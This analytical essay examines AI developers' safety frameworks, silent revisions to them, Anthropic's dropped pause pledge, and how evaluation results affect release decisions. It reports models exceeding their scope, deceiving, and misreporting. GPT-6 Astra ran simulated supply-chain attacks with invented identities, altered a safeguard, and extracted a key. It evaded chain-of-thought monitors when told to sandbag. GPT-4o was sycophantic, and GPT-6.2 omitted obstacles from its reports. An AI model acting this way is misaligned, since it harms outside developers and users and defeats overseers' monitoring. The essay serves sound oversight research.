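Safety frameworks settle in advance part of what a developer will do about a test result. They use if-then commitments, under which a developer whose model can do a certain dangerous thing must have certain protections in place before going on. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, arranged these protections in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the basic set. A model that crossed a capability threshold, for example by giving serious help with a biological weapon, needed ASL-3, which had to withstand sophisticated attackers short of a national government. If Anthropic couldn't provide ASL-3 in time, it had to pause.

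A score below the danger threshold is better evidence of safety if the developer set the threshold before seeing the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model scores above the threshold 80 per cent of the time and a safe one 5 per cent of the time. A score below it is then 4.75 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If staff then dismiss half of the high scores, on the grounds that a task was unrealistic or the model got lucky, they will place 60 per cent of dangerous models and 97.5 per cent of safe ones below the threshold. That verdict is now only about 1.6 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, so it has lost most of its value as evidence even though the test and the scores haven't changed.

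Setting a danger threshold early doesn't help if the threshold is wrong, and a developer that learns something about its tests should change its thresholds. But an outsider who sees only the new wording can't easily tell whether the developer changed it because of something it learned or because it was backing away from its commitment.

### How definite the thresholds are

Many thresholds leave staff a lot of room to interpret a score. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores are partly due to companies not adopting practices their competitors already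 use.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers nobody had yet identified.

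The scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may differ from how carefully they test. Still, vague wording makes it hard to catch a developer breaking its own rule. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may be more useful as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

### Revisions that the developer doesn't point out

Developers also rewrite their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of this rewriting developers disclosed in their own accounts, such as changelogs or announcements.

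Zhu collected 43 versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. For the main analysis, Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of these pairs. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strongly the wording bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

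Four of the twelve pairs belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, which published no account of its revisions. The other eight contained 392 material changes. On Zhu's strict reading, 64 per cent of these were silent, meaning that the company's account did not fully identify them. On the lenient reading, which counts only changes that the account did not mention even in general terms, 30 per cent were silent. The figures differ because some accounts name a subject without saying how it changed. Microsoft's changelog, for instance, mentions "adjusting the update cadence". The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and the new version changed this to at least every twelve.

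Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Some of these turned a fixed threshold into a matter of judgement. Google DeepMind had defined one level of danger as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It deleted the figure and the dates, and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had set a numerical limit on how often a model could lie in a particular test, then replaced it with general criteria for acceptable risk.

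The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them from a single revision by Meta. If these count as changes too, weakenings make up a little under half of the total. Zhu's study therefore does not show that the frameworks have become weaker overall, let alone three-quarters weaker.

Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings, at 70 per cent against 52 per cent on the strict reading. Zhu's counts can be broken down further:

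| Type of change | Account identifies it fully | Account names only the general subject | Account doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added (151) | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| All (392) | 36% | 34% | 30% |

Zhu uses this difference to compare two explanations from the sociology of organisations. Under structural secrecy, information gets lost between specialists, so the people who write a changelog miss the changes they don't know about. That would produce gaps, but there is no obvious reason for the gaps to fall more often on unflattering changes. Decoupling is a gap between what an organisation shows outsiders and what it does. A company that keeps up such an appearance will describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. The pattern of omissions therefore favours decoupling.

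The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Developers left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, 33 per cent against 30. Nearly all of the difference is in the middle column, which covers changes that developers mentioned without saying whether they weakened or strengthened the commitment. This still fits decoupling, because a developer that had loosened a commitment might naturally write "We adjusted the cadence". But the coders also disagreed most about this column. The statistical test behind the comparison (p = 0.022) treats the changes as independent, although many come from the same document. The pattern appears in seven of the eight pairs, but OpenAI's pair has only two strengthenings and Anthropic's largest revision has only four.

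Zhu, the study's only author, held the hypothesis, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes. No other person coded the data. Versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding and all the independent checks. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether a change had been announced was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, so the lower figure is rather uncertain. The strict rate changed little, from 67 to 64 per cent. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

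Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for most revisions of its policy. Zhu traced one small revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, while the two written summaries that came with it left two of them unclear. Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, in which it dropped its promise to pause.

### The pledge to pause

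Anthropic had already weakened the promise once. The 2023 policy committed it "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk until the required safeguards were ready. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account.

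Anthropic kept parts of the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It still introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. It also still promised to pause training if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains neither promise. Anthropic now commits to delay only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It can end the delay once it loses that lead.

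This time the company explained itself at length, writing that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not good evidence that the risk was high. It had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but more powerful models were already available by the time such studies were finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the strongest protections looked impossible for one company to build. RAND, an American research organisation, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider that appears in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

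Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in a personal capacity that one reason for it was "an enormous amount of pressure" he had felt to find that models lacked the abilities in question. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without something like a pause, possibly for years, so declaring a threshold crossed could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He did not think, however, that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

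The testimony supports his case for the new policy, so it isn't quite an admission against interest. Still, few people inside a developer have described this pressure so plainly. It also points to a difficulty with thresholds. A threshold without consequences is useless, but heavy consequences give the people who measure the model a reason to find it just below the threshold. Karnofsky expects Anthropic's Risk Reports to be more honest now that an unwelcome conclusion no longer stops the company's work. That is plausible, but the same change removes much of the purpose of measuring.

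Critics mostly object to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks the company was right to admit in advance that it wouldn't keep its word, but notes that people had relied on that word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. When someone complained earlier that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear".

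In the debate after Karnofsky's post, Hubinger argued that he had been right, because the lines were clear and he had never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't move them. Habryka replied that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He seems right, at least about what "commitment" means to most people. Habryka also considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should abandon it, so the two sides disagree less about the decision than about what the company owes for it.

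Defenders also point out that the pledge was always conditional. The 2023 policy had a narrow exception for extreme emergencies, and a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, discusses this escape clause and concludes that the company never corrected people who thought the pledge was binding. Mowshowitz adds that the old clause covered a company following a reckless rival, whereas Anthropic may now cross a threshold first.

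Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were at first against the revision but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They still worry that other companies will copy the looser promises without copying the new reports. They also think a company that says only collective action can work should push harder for regulation.

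On the reassurance account, a company will change its criteria when a result threatens to be expensive. Anthropic did change its criteria, though before it had declared that any model had crossed the threshold. But if it had cared only about appearances, it could more easily have kept ASL-4 and ASL-5, which it had left largely undefined, and defined them in a way that was easy to satisfy. Anthropic acknowledged that it had this option, and it instead chose a change that brought bad headlines. The episode is better evidence about whether a voluntary threshold can bind a company than about why Anthropic tests its models. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

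### When developers say a model may have crossed the line

Developers have also declared thresholds reached, or possibly reached, when they could have argued the opposite.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company acted as a precaution and might remove the measures if further tests showed they were unnecessary. The company had begun preparing after an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested below the threshold but close enough to suggest that a successor might cross it.

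The declaration led Anthropic to restrict the model's answers and guard the model more closely. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations as they happen, began to block a narrow range of answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expanded its monitoring and offered rewards to people who could defeat the new defences. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed.

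Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very like its framework. The work needed help from many departments whose staff had other priorities, and a public target gave them a reason to cooperate. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew people away from ordinary security. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against theft by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky believes that if it didn't, Anthropic probably met the standard even without its limits on outgoing data. So even after a company accepts that a threshold applies, people can disagree about how strict its requirements are.

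The precautionary label also causes some confusion. One reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a 2025 post that accused the company of changing an earlier promise, couldn't see how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. The protections are the same for the user, but the evidence about the model's danger is very different. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

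In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It therefore applied the safeguards its framework requires at that level, including automated monitors that checked conversations about biology and could block an answer.

OpenAI went from doubt about Astra's cyber abilities to a definite Critical rating within a month, and released the model two days after announcing the rating. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted its checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and monitored its tool use. OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, though the Hugging Face breach gave it reason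 to do that even without the rating.

The designation also affected customers. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate activity, even in work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review the flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's API would stop. Companies don't usually like to interrupt paying customers, so the designation had a real downside for OpenAI.

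The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports some of the test results behind the release. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, against 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with this improvement, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts were independent, so the other safeguards have to catch those cases. OpenAI also gave the models difficult tasks with forbidden systems within reach. Astra stayed within its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to access the forbidden systems in 56 per cent of comparable tests.

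A desire to reassure explains the announcements better than it explains the inconvenience to customers. In Astra's case, the "Critical" label may also be partly an advertisement, since a model that can break into hardened systems is probably very good at programming. Advertising explains Anthropic's controls on its weights less well, because those controls do nothing for customers.

But all three products went on sale. In each case the developer could meet the threshold by adding affordable protections that it already had or could build in weeks. The declarations are good evidence that thresholds lead companies to add protections, but they provide little evidence about thresholds whose only remedy is to stop. Anthropic thought it was approaching a threshold of that kind when it changed its policy.

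### Ruling out the AI research threshold

Several frameworks have a threshold for models that could take over AI research, because such a model might speed up the development of more dangerous ones. This threshold is hard to test for. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its High level at a model that would help as much as giving every researcher at the company a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. No benchmark measures that directly, so someone has to judge whether a set of scores amounts to it.

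Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy set its next threshold at a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that month, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had reached the top of most of its automated tests for this ability, so those tests no longer helped to rule out the ability. The company relied mainly on a staff survey, in which none of the 16 respondents thought that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

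The survey is real evidence, because people who work with a model every day know a good deal about where it fails, probably more than they could learn from a saturated benchmark. However, nobody knows how often staff are wrong about this kind of question. Even with no dissent among the 16 respondents, the usual statistical calculation would allow up to 17 per cent of similar staff to disagree, and it concerns what staff believe rather than what the model can do. The answers weren't independent either, since the respondents worked for the same company on the same model and could talk to one another. Many of them presumably knew that a different answer might hurt their employer. Mowshowitz thought that by Opus 4.6 Anthropic was mostly deciding by whether its own arguments seemed reasonable, which seems a fair description of a threshold decision that rests on a staff survey.

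Anthropic had already decided to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its new models, rather than depend on a fine judgement about whether they had crossed the threshold. Those reports were close to what a crossing would have required, so Anthropic did not use the survey to avoid all of that work. This is evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't make the survey any better at detecting the ability.

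Later the same month, version 3.0 of the policy removed the entry-level researcher threshold. According to Williams and Freund, a single threshold now replaces the two old ones, and a model reaches it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had previously used that description for the higher threshold. The company also no longer promises an "affirmative case", a written argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level, which the lower threshold would have triggered. Anthropic's models were judged to be below the next research threshold both before and after February, so a reader who compared only those verdicts would not learn that the threshold had risen.

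Google DeepMind made a smaller edit with a similar effect. Passages Zhu quotes show that its first research threshold used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI development. The new wording keeps only "has been used". Testers can try to find out before release whether a model could speed up AI research, but they can't find out whether it has done so until people have used it.

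## Whether test results change release decisions

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model that has failed a safety test. The company's 2025 framework lets this person accept whatever risk remains once the safeguards are in place. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation but can't block a release by withholding it. The framework's first version, from 2023, stated that leadership could decide without the group.

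OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the board's Safety and Security Committee had the authority to halt a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to say whether the committee had ever used it. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework may change these powers.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually make release decisions without the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's main influence is slower, through its power to appoint a majority of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required corporate governance bodies, such as internal councils, to approve the plan for a dangerous model, but didn't name a person who makes the final decision. A council may resist pressure better than one executive, but it makes it more difficult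 to hold anyone responsible for the decision.

None of the three companies lets its testers overrule executives. This arrangement is ordinary corporate practice and doesn't show that anyone ignores the tests.

After a bad test result, a company can cancel the release, delay it while staff fix the problem, restrict who may use the model and for what, or release the model with an explanation, usually in the system card. An explanation is the easiest option, but it may also be the right one if the problem is small, so whether the decision was sound depends on what the company knew when it signed off.

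### Less time to find anything

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) reported that staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before that testing began. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

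The reassurance account predicts this order of events, in which the company sets the launch date first and fits the testing in before it. But the tests finished before the launch, and OpenAI's published ratings put GPT-4o below its High level in every category. OpenAI didn't have to choose between acting on a bad result and launching on schedule, so we can't infer from this episode which it would have chosen. A bad result would still have come at a very inconvenient time, because the launch date was already set.

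A year later, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside groups now had days instead of months to test new models. GPT-4's testers had about six months, and one of them told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

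A company that can run a thousand copies of a model at once may learn more in three days in 2026 than it did in three weeks in 2023, but other parts of the work are harder to speed up. A biologist still needs time to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model, and somebody has to read enough transcripts to notice that the grader is wrong. If testers need two months to bring out an ability, a one-week test will miss it, and they will report in good faith that they found nothing. Shorter testing therefore makes testers more likely to miss hazards, whatever the company's motives.

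Testing windows have remained short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of the model, and had fast access with the model's reasoning visible on only two of them. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but it mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo rightly judged that, given how little time it had and how aware the model was of the tests, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

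### Testers who thought a model felt off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and then published an account of the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to set against the good results. OpenAI released the update on the basis of those results and later called this the wrong decision.

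This case fits weak detection better than reassurance. Managers did discount a warning, and like Columbia's managers they were sceptical only of the bad news, which points towards reassurance. But the good numbers were meant to inform OpenAI itself, and at the time no outsider was asking for a sycophancy test. The company measured whether users liked the model, and users like flattery. Part of the update was a new training signal that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test was liable to reward the same fault that the training had introduced.

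OpenAI's response is also consistent with a sincere search for hazards that relied on a poor test. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI had thus said in advance how it would act, and the next year and a half offered some chances to check whether it did.

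### What OpenAI knew about Astra

GPT-6 Astra went through three of the four outcomes in about a month. In early August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It also introduced blocking alignment evaluations, which a model has to pass before employees can use it widely. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reported that all paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it within days.

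OpenAI only briefly limited who could use Astra, and its limits on what the model would do mattered more. Gooding explains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to build a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI planned to relax some of these limits for approved defenders in the following weeks. The hazard-detection account explains these limits quite well, since OpenAI withheld from most customers the ability that its tests had flagged.

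UK AISI had found a different problem with what Astra did on its own initiative. The institute gave it difficult simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra went after open-source projects on the simulated internet instead of its assigned targets inside the exercise. This was a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people's systems depend on. Astra wrote malicious code for these projects and invented identities to deceive their developers, making honest contributions first to win their trust. Other AI models simulated all the responses, so nobody was harmed.

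OpenAI knew about this behaviour by the day of release. The system card has the same date and includes the institute's findings. OpenAI has edited the card several times since, but its change log doesn't list those findings as an addition, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst note from the next day, already mentions them. The general problem had also appeared in an earlier UK AISI exercise with real internet access, in which the institute identified 19 events where agents went beyond the permitted targets. OpenAI acknowledged that two of them involved its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

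It is less clear whether OpenAI knew how often the behaviour occurred. The system card reports it in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, falling to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports its figure as 29.2 per cent of runs. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since 60 out of 499 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9.5 to 15 per cent. The institute may have changed the scenarios between the two sets of results, or counted something different. Neither account reconciles the figures, and neither shows that OpenAI had the higher one when it released the model.

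The missing comparison matters more than the gap. OpenAI presented Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the tests in the card support that. But the card gives no result for Sol on the supply-chain test. The institute's later account does, and there the order is reversed:

| What the model did | Who ran the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked planted targets outside its hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
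| Tried to get round a warning or access block | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Did something seriously out of bounds in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack on simulated outsiders | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

On 3 September, the card showed Astra improving on Sol in every row except the last, which had no figure to compare. The last row doesn't prove that Astra behaves worse, because a supply-chain attack is hard and Sol may have tried and failed where Astra succeeded. Astra also often asked for permission, which Sol never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the question.

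OpenAI published the institute's finding and released the model. Two days earlier, it had announced that its safeguards were sufficient, including the monitoring that is supposed to stop Astra from acting without authorisation. It is therefore hard to see what the finding changed. The date of formal sign-off isn't public, so we can't be sure that the executives had the result when they decided.

There was a reasonable case for going ahead with the release. UK AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers that normally block such attacks, and explicit instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, sometimes because it had spotted real mistakes in the simulation, and it might have behaved better if it had believed the developers were real people. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its results. It also noted that other companies' models had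 wrongly described a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope, so Astra's suspicion is only partly reassuring.

OpenAI's case is weaker where it relies on the remaining safeguards. According to Gooding, the monitoring runs alongside the model's work instead of approving each step in advance, so Astra may finish a harmful action before anything stops it. Coverage also varies between products. Vague instructions are common, and an operator who writes them gets results closer to the 12 per cent condition than to the 0.4 per cent one.

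Gooding notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings but included the honeypot comparison, in which Astra had a perfect score. Readers had to open the system card, which runs to tens of thousands of words, to learn about the fake identities. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. The warning is sound, but it would have been more useful at launch, when customers were deciding whether to trust the model.

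On this evidence, testing appears to have detected a cyber hazard and led to restrictions, while the supply-chain finding appears to have been noted without further action. Because both happened in the same launch, a single verdict on the Astra release isn't much use.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

Later that month OpenAI scrapped the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives the company's stated reason, which is that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the decision followed internal safety tests and that the release had been due in October.

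This is the best evidence among the 2026 release decisions that evaluations detect hazards. The faults were behavioural, and OpenAI had promised after the sycophancy episode to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch. No framework threshold forced the decision, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale with a Critical rating. No customer had used the model, so complaints could not have prompted the decision either.

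Being seen to hold a model back can also help a company's reputation, particularly when the company is in trouble. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in September both OpenAI and Anthropic were saying publicly that it would make sense to pace development. Whether a stop is good evidence that test results change decisions therefore depends partly on what the company gave up by stopping.

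GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months after the announcement and about a month after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. In the meantime OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. It also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model of the cancelled generation, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses as a baseline for the new version. OpenAI therefore lost the extra business that a better flagship would have brought in for some weeks, during what Bloomberg calls a heated battle with Anthropic. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time and had put off its stock-market listing until the next year, but Bloomberg doesn't connect either fact with the cancelled model.

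That cost is probably large in dollars, but small compared with the cost of stopping for a year. A company interested only in reassurance might well have paid it. By the earlier reasoning about costly delays, the likelihood ratio still favours detection, but by perhaps 2 or 3 rather than 20.

The replacement, GPT-6.2, may have shared one of the faults for which OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Problems with how the model told users what it had done were one of OpenAI's two grounds for rejecting GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and still slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. Without GPT-6.1's scores, or the score it would have needed for release, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI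 fixed the fault, reduced it, or accepted in November a fault it had rejected in September.

The evidence from Meta is weaker. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg cited his company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. We would expect such delays if evaluations detect hazards. But he mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and a company can argue better against imposed restraint when it can point to its own. Models can also be late for several reasons, of which safety is the most respectable to give. Before counting the delay as strong evidence, one would want to know which test failed and when, the original launch date, and what had changed by the time the model came out.

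### The same warning twice

OpenAI monitors its models partly by having another AI system read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The method fails if a model can misbehave without writing down anything incriminating, and Astra was better at this than its predecessor.

Gooding reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, the monitors that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases on one benchmark and none on another. One component of the production system caught 2.1 per cent under the strongest instructions to evade it. OpenAI wrote that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this covertly. The tests measured what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI had no evidence of it trying unprompted. Still, covert underperformance would undermine the evaluations that a sign-off depends on.

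OpenAI released Astra anyway, saying that its alignment evaluations showed Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. This reasoning is partly circular, because a model that can hide its misbehaviour will also tend to do well on evaluations of its behaviour. OpenAI's honeypot tests look at what the model did, but its comparison of 54,218 simulated coding tasks relied heavily on reading the chain of thought.

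OpenAI warned in the system card that if later models showed similar declines, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. According to Futurum Group, the company also said it wouldn't tolerate further decline without new ways to verify alignment. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. The company reported this in the new system card and released the model with wider monitoring and stronger containment for its internal training and testing.

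Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting such things plainly but sees no sign of a plan to fix the problem. Monitors that check a model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Even so, two releases with the same written warning resemble the kind of record Vaughan found in the shuttle programme, though two are too few to establish a trend. A third release with a further decline and another candid warning would be fairly strong evidence that the warning has become routine.

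This case suggests that candour is not good evidence that a process is working. OpenAI found the problem, measured it, and described it publicly about as frankly as a critic would have, but both releases still went ahead.

### The releases nobody stopped

Outsiders know of a handful of cases where a developer held back or limited a model after a bad test result, but they don't know how many bad results there were, so they can't tell how often one changes a release. A company that stopped one release would have the same public record whether it had four serious failures before launch or forty.

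The missing figure could also make the critics' case look stronger than it is, because a model that failed in March may return in June, repaired and under another name. GPT-6.1 Astra became public knowledge because people expected it. If OpenAI's blocking evaluations before internal use work, they should also stop several checkpoints that never had a name.

System cards list some of the bad results that companies accepted when they released a model. Astra went on sale with a card that reports the supply-chain attacks, the decline in monitoring and the high rate of test awareness. The card also reports 34 serious flags in simulated coding work. In one case, Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol was.

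Every capable model has some bad results, and a company that stopped for each of them would never release anything, so it would be unfair to treat that list as a series of failures to act. But there is no public definition of how bad a model's behaviour must be to stop a release, although there is a loose one for dangerous abilities. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 for poor respect for scope, but released GPT-6 with a 12 per cent rate of unsanctioned attacks in one outside test of scope. Perhaps GPT-6.1 was far worse. If OpenAI published the rejected model's results alongside those of the models it accepted, readers could see roughly where it draws the line, with no obvious risk to security.

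Late publication also makes it harder to tell whether test results changed a release decision. UK AISI's fuller account of Astra appeared 25 days after the model went on sale. For GPT-6.2, the gap was two weeks. The institute had built a cyber test that it expected to use for months, and the new model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. That may be a good answer, but customers and other governments heard both the result and the reply only after the release decision had been made.

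### Whether the people who sign understand the evidence

A chief executive who has every test result on time and wants to do the right thing may still not understand the results. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this used to be a smaller worry, because a good safety case was so hard to write that its existence showed that at least its writers understood the system. Now companies work under time pressure, and AI systems can produce coherent documents that nobody has thought through. A system card or safety case may therefore no longer show that anyone understands what is in it.

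Their remedy is to let others examine the decision-maker's understanding. The person who signs would write a short statement claiming to understand four things well enough for this decision: the argument that the system is safe, the system and the setting it will work in, the decision itself, and why the company has framed the decision that way. The signer would have to show they can explain each one, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The statement would also list what the signer does not understand and say whether it matters.

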